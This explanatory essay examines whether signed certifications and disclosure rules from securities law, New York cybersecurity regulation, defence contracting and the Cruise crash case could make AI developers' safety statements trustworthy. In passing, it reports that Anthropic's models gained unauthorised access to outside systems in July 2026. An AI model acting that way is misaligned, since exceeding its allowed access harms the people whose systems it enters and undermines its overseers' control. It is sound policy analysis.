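Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. The filing's risk factors section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

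Andreessen Horowitz predicted that legal liability would make developers list every conceivable danger, and the length of Anthropic's risk-factor section fits that prediction. But AI is not the only explanation for the length, since the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, has 50,400 words of risk factors. A long list can also cover the most important risks only briefly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about risks to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus.

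The filing does not need a section 302 certificate, because that section covers annual and quarterly reports. Officers and directors sign it under the Securities Act of 1933, and investors can sue them if it contains a material falsehood. To defend themselves, the signers generally have to show that they investigated reasonably and believed what it said. Carelessness can therefore cost them money, whereas section 906 punishes only knowing falsehood.

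Once Anthropic is listed, its chief executive and chief financial officer will have to certify every annual and quarterly report. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) explains that the certification also covers material non-financial information. The table applies the rules to some statements an AI developer might make.

| Statement | Do the officers certify it? |
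|---|---|
| Revenue in the annual report | Yes |
| "Our models did not break into outside systems this quarter", in a quarterly report | Yes, if it is material to investors |
| The same sentence in a system card or blog post | No |
| A prompt announcement of a major incident on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for current events | No, but the company's disclosure controls must cover it |
| A "low" rating in a risk report | No, unless the company repeats it in an annual or quarterly report |
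| A confidential summary for California's Office of Emergency Services | No |

Statements outside the certificates still carry legal risk. If Anthropic invented a score in a system card and investors relied on it, the investors or the SEC could sue for securities fraud, although no officer would have personally certified the score.

Even in a quarterly report, the certificate covers a test result only if it is material, which in securities law means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Suppose a developer reports a completion rate of 5.2% in its novice trial when the true figure was 30%. Investors might care a great deal if the true figure would have delayed a profitable launch or led regulators to restrict the model. But if the company could release the model anyway and expected no lawsuits, its lawyers could argue that the difference was immaterial, however much it mattered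 to public safety. A developer could also leave out the trial, unless the omission made something else in the report misleading.

Risk factors present a related problem because companies usually word them as things that "could" happen. In a case against Google's parent company, *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court held that such a warning can mislead investors if the event has already happened. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic could not safely warn in a quarterly report that its models "could" gain unauthorised access to outside systems without mentioning that they already had.

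The rules on controls may affect safety work more than the requirement to certify that reports are accurate. Officers will have to certify that they have a system that brings them material information while the company prepares each report. If another gap like the eleven-month one in Anthropic's safety classifiers were material to investors, officers would need a way to learn of it in time for the next report. The SEC recommends a committee to decide what is material, and a company like Anthropic would be wise to include someone from its safety team.

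Other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley would hardly apply to AI testing. The duty to report even small frauds to the auditors covers fraud by managers and people with an important role in financial controls, so it would probably not cover an engineer who made up a score on a biology safety test. Executives have to repay bonuses only when a company restates its accounts, so the rule would not apply to a corrected count of safety incidents, such as Anthropic's change from three to four in September.

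Google's parent company is already publicly traded, and its officers certify its reports every quarter. In the spring of 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available three weeks before publishing any account of its safety tests, and the officers' certifications did not cover the missing model card.

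## Signed cybersecurity certifications in New York and in US government contracting

Cybersecurity certificates resemble AI safety statements more closely than company accounts do, because the signer vouches for safeguards that other people built and that can fail unnoticed. Banks, insurers and other financial firms have filed such certificates in New York since 2018. The US government has also used signed security statements from defence contractors and software suppliers. New York's certificates are the most directly connected to AI, because the department that collects them will oversee frontier developers from January 2027.

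### A certificate or an admission

The New York State Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, took effect in March 2017. Firms must assess their risks, write security policies and report serious attacks within 72 hours. They must also use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. They must tell the Department by April 15 each year whether they complied during the previous calendar year.

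At first a firm could only certify that it had complied with the rule. JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that a firm could not truthfully sign if it had found any shortfall, however minor and however quickly it fixed the problem. Few large firms get through a year without an overlooked server or an outdated policy, so the rule probably pushed some fairly honest executives into signing statements that were not quite true.

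The Department amended the regulation in November 2023, and firms now file either a certification that they materially complied or an acknowledgment of noncompliance. The acknowledgment must identify every section the firm materially breached, describe the nature and extent of each breach, and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that they are complete.

The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer (CISO) sign whichever document the firm files. If the firm has no CISO, the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity signs in that role, according to the text of *500.17(b)(2)* on myctrl.tools. At a small insurance agency, one person may hold both jobs. Big I New York's guide for such agencies, *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, tells that person to sign in both spaces, which makes the second signature a formality.

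Neither filing is sworn, but firms must keep the documents that support it for five years. The original regulation, which Proteus Cyber reproduces, also required them to record any systems that needed material improvement and to let the Department inspect those records. An examiner who doubts a certificate can therefore ask for the supporting documents, and a firm that has none would be breaking the rule regardless of what the executive believed when signing.

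AI developers have no equivalent of New York's acknowledgment. A developer might promise in its framework to assign every model a risk tier for loss of control, then release one without a tier, as the Midas Project alleges OpenAI did. A rule like New York's would let the company admit the omission and give a date for fixing it. An executive who certified compliance anyway would find it harder to argue that the law had left no honest choice. The word "material" would still leave some room for evasion, because the company initially decides whether a missing tier is serious enough to acknowledge.

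### Three cases of false certification

The Department has settled several cases over false certificates through consent orders, in which a company agrees to a penalty without a trial.

| Company and year of order | What it certified | What the Department found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential Mortgage Services, 2021 | Compliance for 2019 | No adequate risk assessment, and a breach the company had neither fully investigated nor reported | $1.5 million |
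| First Unum and Paul Revere, 2021 | Compliance, despite two successful attacks | Multi-factor authentication incomplete at first and later misconfigured | $1.8 million and an outside audit |
| Healthplex, 2025 | Compliance for 2018 to 2021 | No multi-factor authentication for logins from outside, and no policy for deleting old data | $2 million and an outside audit |

Healthplex manages dental insurance. According to Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail*, one of its employees entered a password after receiving a phishing email about an incoming fax, which gave the attacker more than 100,000 emails from the previous 20 years. The company learned of the attack in November 2021 but did not tell the Department until April 2022. It filed its certificates on time, but the National Law Review reports that the Department called them improper because safeguards were missing. Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways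 from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* lists a fifth false certificate, for 2017.

By the April 2022 deadline for certifying 2021, Healthplex had known about the attack for more than four months, so whoever signed that certificate had an obvious reason to check whether multi-factor authentication was on. A technician could have found out in an afternoon. The earlier certificates are more typical of the problem. The company could file them every year because nobody outside it was checking.

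Examiners visiting Residential Mortgage Services in 2020 found evidence of a breach from the year before, in which an employee had repeatedly approved login requests from an intruder. If the Department had only collected certificates, it would have had one from this company stating that it complied. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* (2021) treats the case as a warning about unsupported self-certifications.

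The insurers First Unum and Paul Revere had a better excuse. By the time of the second attack, First Unum had introduced multi-factor authentication, but a settings error let people at more internet addresses than intended skip it. The executives may not have known this. Linklaters' *NYDFS to covered entities take your annual certifications seriously* suggests that many people at large organisations, and perhaps the Department, would find the slow introduction and the error reasonable, but that the Department will not tolerate what it sees as a false certification. Perjury law would excuse a signer who had checked the safeguards and honestly believed they worked.

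A false certificate does not clearly lead to a larger fine. In April 2026 two Delta Dental companies agreed to pay $2.25 million, more than Healthplex paid, and Crowell & Moring's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* attributes the penalty to weak data-disposal policies, vague incident plans and late notice of an attack. The cases differ too much for a precise comparison. The companies in the table, rather than the signers, paid for the false certificates, so the personal threat that made an oath effective in the SB 1047 calculation was largely missing.

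The certificates probably had more effect inside firms that were never named in an enforcement order. Every spring, a chief executive has to ask a security chief whether the safeguards work, and the security chief has to sign the answer. Firms don't publish their filings, so it is unknown how often this leads to repairs.

The regulation works partly because many of its requirements are specific, such as having multi-factor authentication on a system. But the Department can also enforce vaguer duties. In August 2026 it fined Order Express, a money-transfer company, $250,000 after finding that its risk assessment was not "sufficient to inform the design of its cybersecurity program" (quoted in Data Protection Report, *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment*, 2026). By contrast, US frontier AI laws mostly let the state punish a developer for ignoring its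 own framework, not for writing a poor one.

### The RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, although she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The final version closely follows California's SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two laws identical.

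The earlier version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* banned only knowing falsehoods in the documents the law required, according to Jones Walker in January. The final text adopts California's broader ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a careless misstatement can also lead to a fine. It also adopts California's good-faith exception.

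The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Three deficient transparency reports could cost a company $7 million, compared with $3 million in California if each report counts as one violation. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. They must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule.

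New York also requires registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company also pays a share of the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information it submitted. The Act doesn't require test results in the statement or designate an officer to sign it.

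The office could perhaps add a signature requirement by regulation. The Act lets it adopt rules, prescribe the form and contents of the disclosure statement, and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The Department, which houses the office, created its own cybersecurity certificate by regulation. A developer might object that the power to require more information does not include the power to make executives vouch for it, and no court has considered the question.

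No rule proposed by mid-November 2026 appears to include a certification. The office, called DIGIT, opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the new system as one of registration, incident reports, fees and lawsuits. Hochul has suggested other requirements, including a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

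If the office wanted a certificate, the 2023 cybersecurity form would be a good template. Two executives could certify that the developer had completed every assessment its framework required for each model it released that year, or list the assessments it had missed. The developer could check this from its records, and nobody would have to swear that a model was safe.

But the signature would have less support than it does in finance. The RAISE Act requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their publications for five years, but not the raw results of their tests. It also gives DIGIT no explicit power to inspect those results, whereas the Department's examiners routinely visit the firms it licenses. DIGIT would have to require record-keeping in its rules and find people who can read the records. It hired its first full-time employee only in September. A new research centre at Binghamton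 University, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, will evaluate AI systems independently and help review frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### Contractors that marked their own work

The Pentagon has a fuller record of what happens when companies grade themselves. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 security requirements, and since late 2020 many have had to enter a score in a government database. Scores range from −203 to a perfect 110. A contractor loses one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance, so one that lacks only multi-factor authentication scores 105.

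In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 its consultant told it the true score was −142. The company left the old score in the database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case, which a whistleblower had started.

It is harder to say how common this was. Singh (2026), writing for a compliance vendor, estimates that contractors' self-reported scores are roughly 100 points higher than outside assessors' scores. Vendors that help contractors prepare for assessments benefit from alarming numbers, and the companies that hire assessors may not be typical. But even half that gap would make the scores nearly useless for deciding which contractor to trust with military data.

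The Justice Department accused Georgia Tech of reporting a cybersecurity score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist, when its research laboratories used many separate systems. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 in 2025 to settle the case, and no court decided whether the accusation was true. An AI developer could make the same kind of false statement by testing one version of a model and certifying the result for another.

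The government brought these cases under the False Claims Act, a civil law against defrauding it. The government can recover three times its losses, and whistleblowers can sue on its behalf for part of the proceeds (Holland & Knight, 2021). The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000. The Act's definition of "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth and deliberate ignorance of it, so a company can be liable even if its executive avoided reading the security report.

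Rewards for whistleblowers matter because tripling the damages is not enough to deter lying unless someone who has seen the real score comes forward. As a rough example, if a false score earns a contractor $50 million and costs the government the same amount, the contractor would owe $150 million in damages. Lying then loses money on average only if the chance of having to pay is greater than one in three. At the 10% chance in the SB 1047 example, the expected cost would be $15 million, which is less than the $50 million gain.

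Employees have sued over cybersecurity fraud fairly often. Chopra (2026) counts seven cybersecurity fraud settlements in 2025. Singh counts nine in fiscal year 2025, worth $52 million in total, and says whistleblowers filed five of the cases. The RAISE Act gives employees no comparable way to sue. Only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties, and an employee who reports a false test result gets no share of the fine.

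### Outside assessment and an annual affirmation

The Pentagon concluded that it needed to check the scores contractors gave themselves. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, contractors with less sensitive information can still assess themselves, but many that handle more sensitive material will need an accredited outsider to assess them every three years. The programme began on November 10, 2025, and the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sets out a rollout in four phases over three years.

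A company that narrowly misses the standard can get a conditional pass if it scores at least 88 of the 110 points and has left only certain less important requirements unmet. It then has 180 days to fix them. Like New York's acknowledgment, the conditional pass lets a company report a problem honestly, but the company must reach a minimum score and doesn't set its own deadline.

Between assessments, a senior manager, the affirming official, must confirm every year that the company still complies. Smithers' *What the SPRS CMMC Affirmation Says* reproduces the standard text, which names the official and the company. The official must have reviewed the submission and attests that the systems within the assessment's scope "IS/ARE compliant". Unlike the chief executives who swore to their accounts in 2002, the official cannot add "to the best of my knowledge". The form includes a warning of prosecution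 under section 1001 and liability under the False Claims Act. An acquisition rule in the Federal Register requires subcontractors to submit affirmations too.

MORSECORP kept its reported score of 104 for 11 months after being told it was wrong. An annual affirmation under CMMC would not have prevented the original report, but a named manager would soon have had to repeat the score or correct it. The signature is most useful here because it stops a company from letting an old statement stand by doing nothing. AI developers have a similar problem, since a risk rating that was right in February may be wrong by August, after the company has trained a stronger model.

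The outside assessor addresses a different weakness, which is that a manager may sign without knowing the company's real score. The assessor and the company use the same 110 requirements and the same scoring system, so they can compare results line by line. AI auditors do not yet have a standard this precise, so if an auditor and a developer disagreed about whether a model had "significantly helped" novices, they could not settle it by checking a table of points.

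It is too early to tell whether CMMC has made contractors more secure or their scores more accurate. A fair test would compare the affirmations managers sign between assessments with what assessors find at the next one, which is still years away for most companies.

### The software form that nobody inspected

The Biden administration applied a lighter version of the idea to software. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, told agencies to use only software whose makers attested to secure development practices. The government released a common form for these attestations in March 2024. The software maker's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the form to attest that the company consistently followed practices such as protecting the computers on which it builds software and checking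 code for vulnerabilities. The form included a warning that a wilfully false answer might violate section 1001.

If a company could not sign the attestation form, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). That gave suppliers a strong reason to sign. They had much less reason to worry about signing falsely, because companies submitted the form without test results or supporting records, and in most cases no outside assessor reviewed their practices.

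In January 2025 President Biden ordered officials to close this gap. Companies would have had to send evidence with their attestations, and the government's cybersecurity agency would have checked it. The Trump administration withdrew those instructions that June, before they had much effect. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many in the industry took the change as a sign that the administration disliked the form itself.

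On January 23, 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, ended the government-wide certification requirement in a memorandum. He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). He also complained that it had kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored the danger of insecure hardware.

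The complaint that the attestation is burdensome is doubtful. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner did not find it especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standard and produce the evidence in its normal work. He was writing for SAFECode, a software industry group with little reason to defend unnecessary paperwork. His main objection was that the form covered only some of the standard's practices.

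"Unproven" is a fairer criticism. The common form had existed for less than two years, and no false attestation appears to have led to a public penalty in that time. But the administration had already cancelled the checks that might have shown whether companies were telling the truth. In CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*, a former Biden official called the withdrawal the administration's "first major policy step back" on cybersecurity.

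Agencies may still ask suppliers for the form. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for companies, since each agency can now decide what assurance it wants. A supplier that signs the optional form knowing it is false can still face prosecution under section 1001.

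## Self-driving cars: voluntary safety reports and Cruise's false report

US regulators first invited self-driving car companies to publish safety reports, which were voluntary and, unlike the federal software form, did not have to be signed. They later made crash reports compulsory, and in 2024 prosecutors charged Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), with filing a false one. Cruise had made no sworn statement, but its case is the clearest so far of an AI developer paying a criminal fine for misleading a safety regulator.

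### Reports that companies could skip

In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety, invited developers to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment". It suggested 12 topics, including where a car is designed to drive, how the company tests it, and what the car does when something fails or after a crash. Companies did not need NHTSA's approval, and the agency set no common measure of performance. As with a system card, each company decided how much to reveal, so readers had little basis for comparing companies' test results.

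By November 2019 fewer than 20 companies had published an assessment, although more than 60 held permits to test self-driving cars in California alone. That month the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents but cannot make rules, completed its inquiry into the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car had hit her in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, eight months before Uber published its first assessment. The Board noted that the assessments varied widely in detail. It recommended that NHTSA require them from companies testing on public roads and evaluate their contents.

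NHTSA made crash reports compulsory instead. Its June 2021 order required companies to report certain crashes within a day, update the report on the tenth day, and report again in the month after they learned anything important. The form asked for a written description of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and Cruise got into trouble over the post-crash details.

### What Cruise knew by breakfast

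On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. But its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly seven miles an hour.

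Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had then told officials. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise (2024) filed their report with a California regulator. The lawyers worked for the companies involved, so their account is most reliable where it rests on messages that employees wrote at the time.

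Those messages show how quickly the news spread inside Cruise. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer wrote in a channel with 77 employees that the car seemed to have moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. The dragging came up at a 6:00 meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. By then employees also had a 45-second recording from nine cameras that showed the dragging.

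Early news stories had blamed Cruise's car without mentioning the Nissan, and executives were determined to correct them. Just after midnight, the communications team had drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. The team did not yet know this was wrong. Its senior members knew by morning, but the team kept giving reporters the line into the afternoon, along with a 21-second video that ended at the impact. The line stayed in Cruise's media plan until October 13, when a lawyer objected.

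### What Cruise told each audience

| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, October 3 | A video ending at the impact | That the car had stopped immediately |
| San Francisco mayor's office, October 3 | The full video, over a poor connection | Nothing |
| NHTSA, meeting on October 3 | The full video, which cut out before the dragging | Nothing |
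| NHTSA, one-day and ten-day reports | The full video, sent separately on October 3 | Nothing |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), October 3 | Disputed | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials, October 3 | The full video, several times | Confirmed it when asked |
| California Public Utilities Commission, October 3 | No video | Nothing |
| The same commission, October 19 | The full video | That the car had pulled over, but not that it had dragged anyone |

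Cruise's staff had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, they prepared an answer in case someone asked why the car had moved again. According to notes from that session, a deputy general counsel called this the "biggest issue candidly". At the meeting, the video failed, nobody asked about the movement, and nobody from Cruise raised it. One participant told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it received the complete file.

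The DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars, says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remember playing the full version, but one agrees with the DMV, and a forensic search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Cruise's lawyers think the company probably played or tried to play the full video, but that a bad connection may well have hidden the end. They consider the question largely unimportant because nobody mentioned the dragging. Two interviewees had heard that a participant was relieved afterwards that the DMV had missed it.

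The Utilities Commission, which licenses commercial passenger services, heard about the crash by telephone. Its analyst later swore in a declaration that Cruise's representative had not offered to show her a video. The representative says he did offer and she declined, and a colleague's written comment from October 10, before the dispute began, supports him. One of them is presumably misremembering. The dated comment is at least as useful as the sworn declaration for working out what happened.

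### Suspended permits and three fines

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, effective immediately. It said that the car's behaviour raised doubts about the safety of the whole fleet, and that Cruise's omission had hindered the DMV's ability to judge whether the cars were safe. The same day, Cruise published an account that included the dragging. It soon stopped driverless operations in every city, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars.

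On December 1 the Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and for claiming publicly that it had "proactively shared information" with the commission. The order also called for a verified statement, which someone at Cruise would have had to confirm as true. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle, and a judge postponed the statement while the commission considered the offer. The eventual fine was $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

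The federal penalties took longer. Axios' *Cruise discloses federal probes* (2024) reported that Cruise revealed in January 2024 that prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating it. That September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty over the two incomplete reports. In November, it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps its promises.

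The three fines total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of GM. Losing the permits was far more serious, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers in driverless cars in California and had to shelve its plans to expand there. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left the company, and in December 2023 Cruise cut almost a quarter of its workforce. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. The crash and competition from Waymo, Google's sister company, surely contributed to that decision, so the omission does not explain all of it.

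Most American AI developers have nothing comparable to lose. California's SB 53, for instance, does not require a permit that the state could suspend.

### A crime without an oath

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to the office's announcement, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The announcement does not name the statute, but its wording closely follows section 1519 of the federal criminal code, which covers anyone who knowingly "falsifies, or makes a false entry in any record" with that intent (FindLaw, *18 U.S.C. § 1519*). The section requires neither an oath nor a signature. The maximum sentence is 20 years, four times that for perjury, though a company can only be fined.

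Cruise's one-day report was false because it described the Nissan, the woman and the collision but left out the dragging. The form explicitly required post-crash details, although some employees thought they only had to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. Prosecutors said that, given that instruction, the omission made the report "inaccurate and incomplete". Perjury law would have been harder to apply to an omission. A regulator that wants complete AI test results could likewise explicitly require companies to list, for example, every test in which a model exceeded a stated threshold. A company that listed only three of five such tests would then have given a false answer, whether or not anyone had sworn to it.

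Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 pm on October 3 and filed the false report at 2:37 pm. This timing is the best argument that Cruise was not trying to hide anything, and its lawyers relied on it. They concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude.

Ten months after the lawyers finished, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that includes an intent to obstruct or influence the investigation. That is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' conclusion. Prosecutors may have had evidence the lawyers lacked, or read the same evidence less charitably. But a company that can end a criminal case for $500,000 has good reasons to accept a charge it might have beaten in court, and no jury considered whether Cruise had that intent. The prosecutors said they gave weight to Cruise's internal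 investigation, its cooperation and the departure of the employees it held responsible.

The agreement covers the company, not an officer. Choosing an officer would have been difficult, because the paralegal Cruise had assigned to write the report appears not to have known it was incomplete. He told the lawyers that he was unaware of the dragging. He sent his draft for approval to the communications director and two company lawyers, one of whom, the deputy general counsel, had called the dragging the biggest issue that morning, according to the notes. The reviewers had "launching the pedestrian" changed to "deflecting the pedestrian", and nobody discussed adding the dragging.

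For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, particularly on the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her health. The paralegal thought he meant there were no updates at all and filed the old text again without a lawyer's review.

If NHTSA had required the paralegal to swear to the report, he could have done so honestly and the report would have been just as incomplete. A certificate might have worked if the form had required a senior officer to confirm that they had watched the full recording and had described everything the car did until it finally stopped. That officer would have had to learn about the dragging or lie about watching the video. Attention from the top made a difference to the third report, which was filed on November 3 and was the first to describe the dragging. Cruise's chief legal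 officer reviewed it at GM's urging and told staff to make it "complete and accurate", even though another company lawyer thought the dragging could wait for the recall notice.

### How the omission came out

Cruise could not control all the evidence. City officials saw the full video on the afternoon of October 3 and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it. Two days later, a *Forbes* reporter told Cruise that Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, had said the car dragged her. Cruise decided not to respond, and *Forbes* published the claim on October 6. The DMV learned of the movement from another government agency. One Cruise engineer pointed out that anyone could also tell the car had moved by comparing footage from before the impact with bystanders' videos of the car's final position.

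Cruise had to answer to many bodies, so an omission that might have gone unnoticed by one regulator became obvious once officials compared what they had heard. AI developers are starting to face similar overlaps, since the same company may file a Model Report in Brussels, publish a transparency report in California and register in New York. Officials can compare these disclosures only if they are allowed to share them, and much of what they receive is confidential.

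An AI safety test also leaves fewer traces outside the company than a crash on a busy street. If a developer ran a trial with 153 novices in its own laboratory and reported the wrong completion rate, there would be no bystander's video, each participant would know only their own results, and only the company would have the full set. Cruise's case is encouraging about what prosecutors can do once they have a record to compare with a company's statement, but it is little help in estimating how often anyone would find such a record for an AI test.

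### What companies report and certify now

NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, made Cruise report much more than crashes. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report the miles its cars had driven in each zip code, its important software updates, its known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. It also had to say which results would make it reduce operations, much as frontier AI frameworks set thresholds for action, but NHTSA had to agree to the measures. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four. The order did not require an officer to certify any of this. It was to last two years, but GM abandoned robotaxis within three months, so the arrangement was barely tested.

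In June 2025 NHTSA amended its order to give companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging almost 11 hours before they filed, so haste did not cause their omission. The extra time could still help a company whose engineers need a few days to examine a recording, if someone checks the report against what they find.

California's 2018 DMV rules do require a manufacturer to certify, before it puts driverless cars into commercial use, that it has tested them and is satisfied, based on the results, that they are safe for the state's roads. Cruise operated under a permit that required this certification. The crash did not make the certification false, because a company can be sincerely satisfied with a car that later turns out to have a dangerous flaw.

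In April 2025, the DMV proposed broader rules that include a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would also require developers to prepare one. A safety case gives officials much more to examine than a one-sentence declaration that the company is satisfied, and it requires the company to connect each claim to a test or record. With a safety case, an examiner could have asked Cruise for the evidence that its cars would recognise a person trapped underneath.

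A safety case would still depend on the company's judgement about which risks to include, and Cruise's chief executive reportedly described the crash as an extremely rare "edge case". An officer could sensibly swear that the test results behind the safety case were genuine and complete, but not that it covered every such event.
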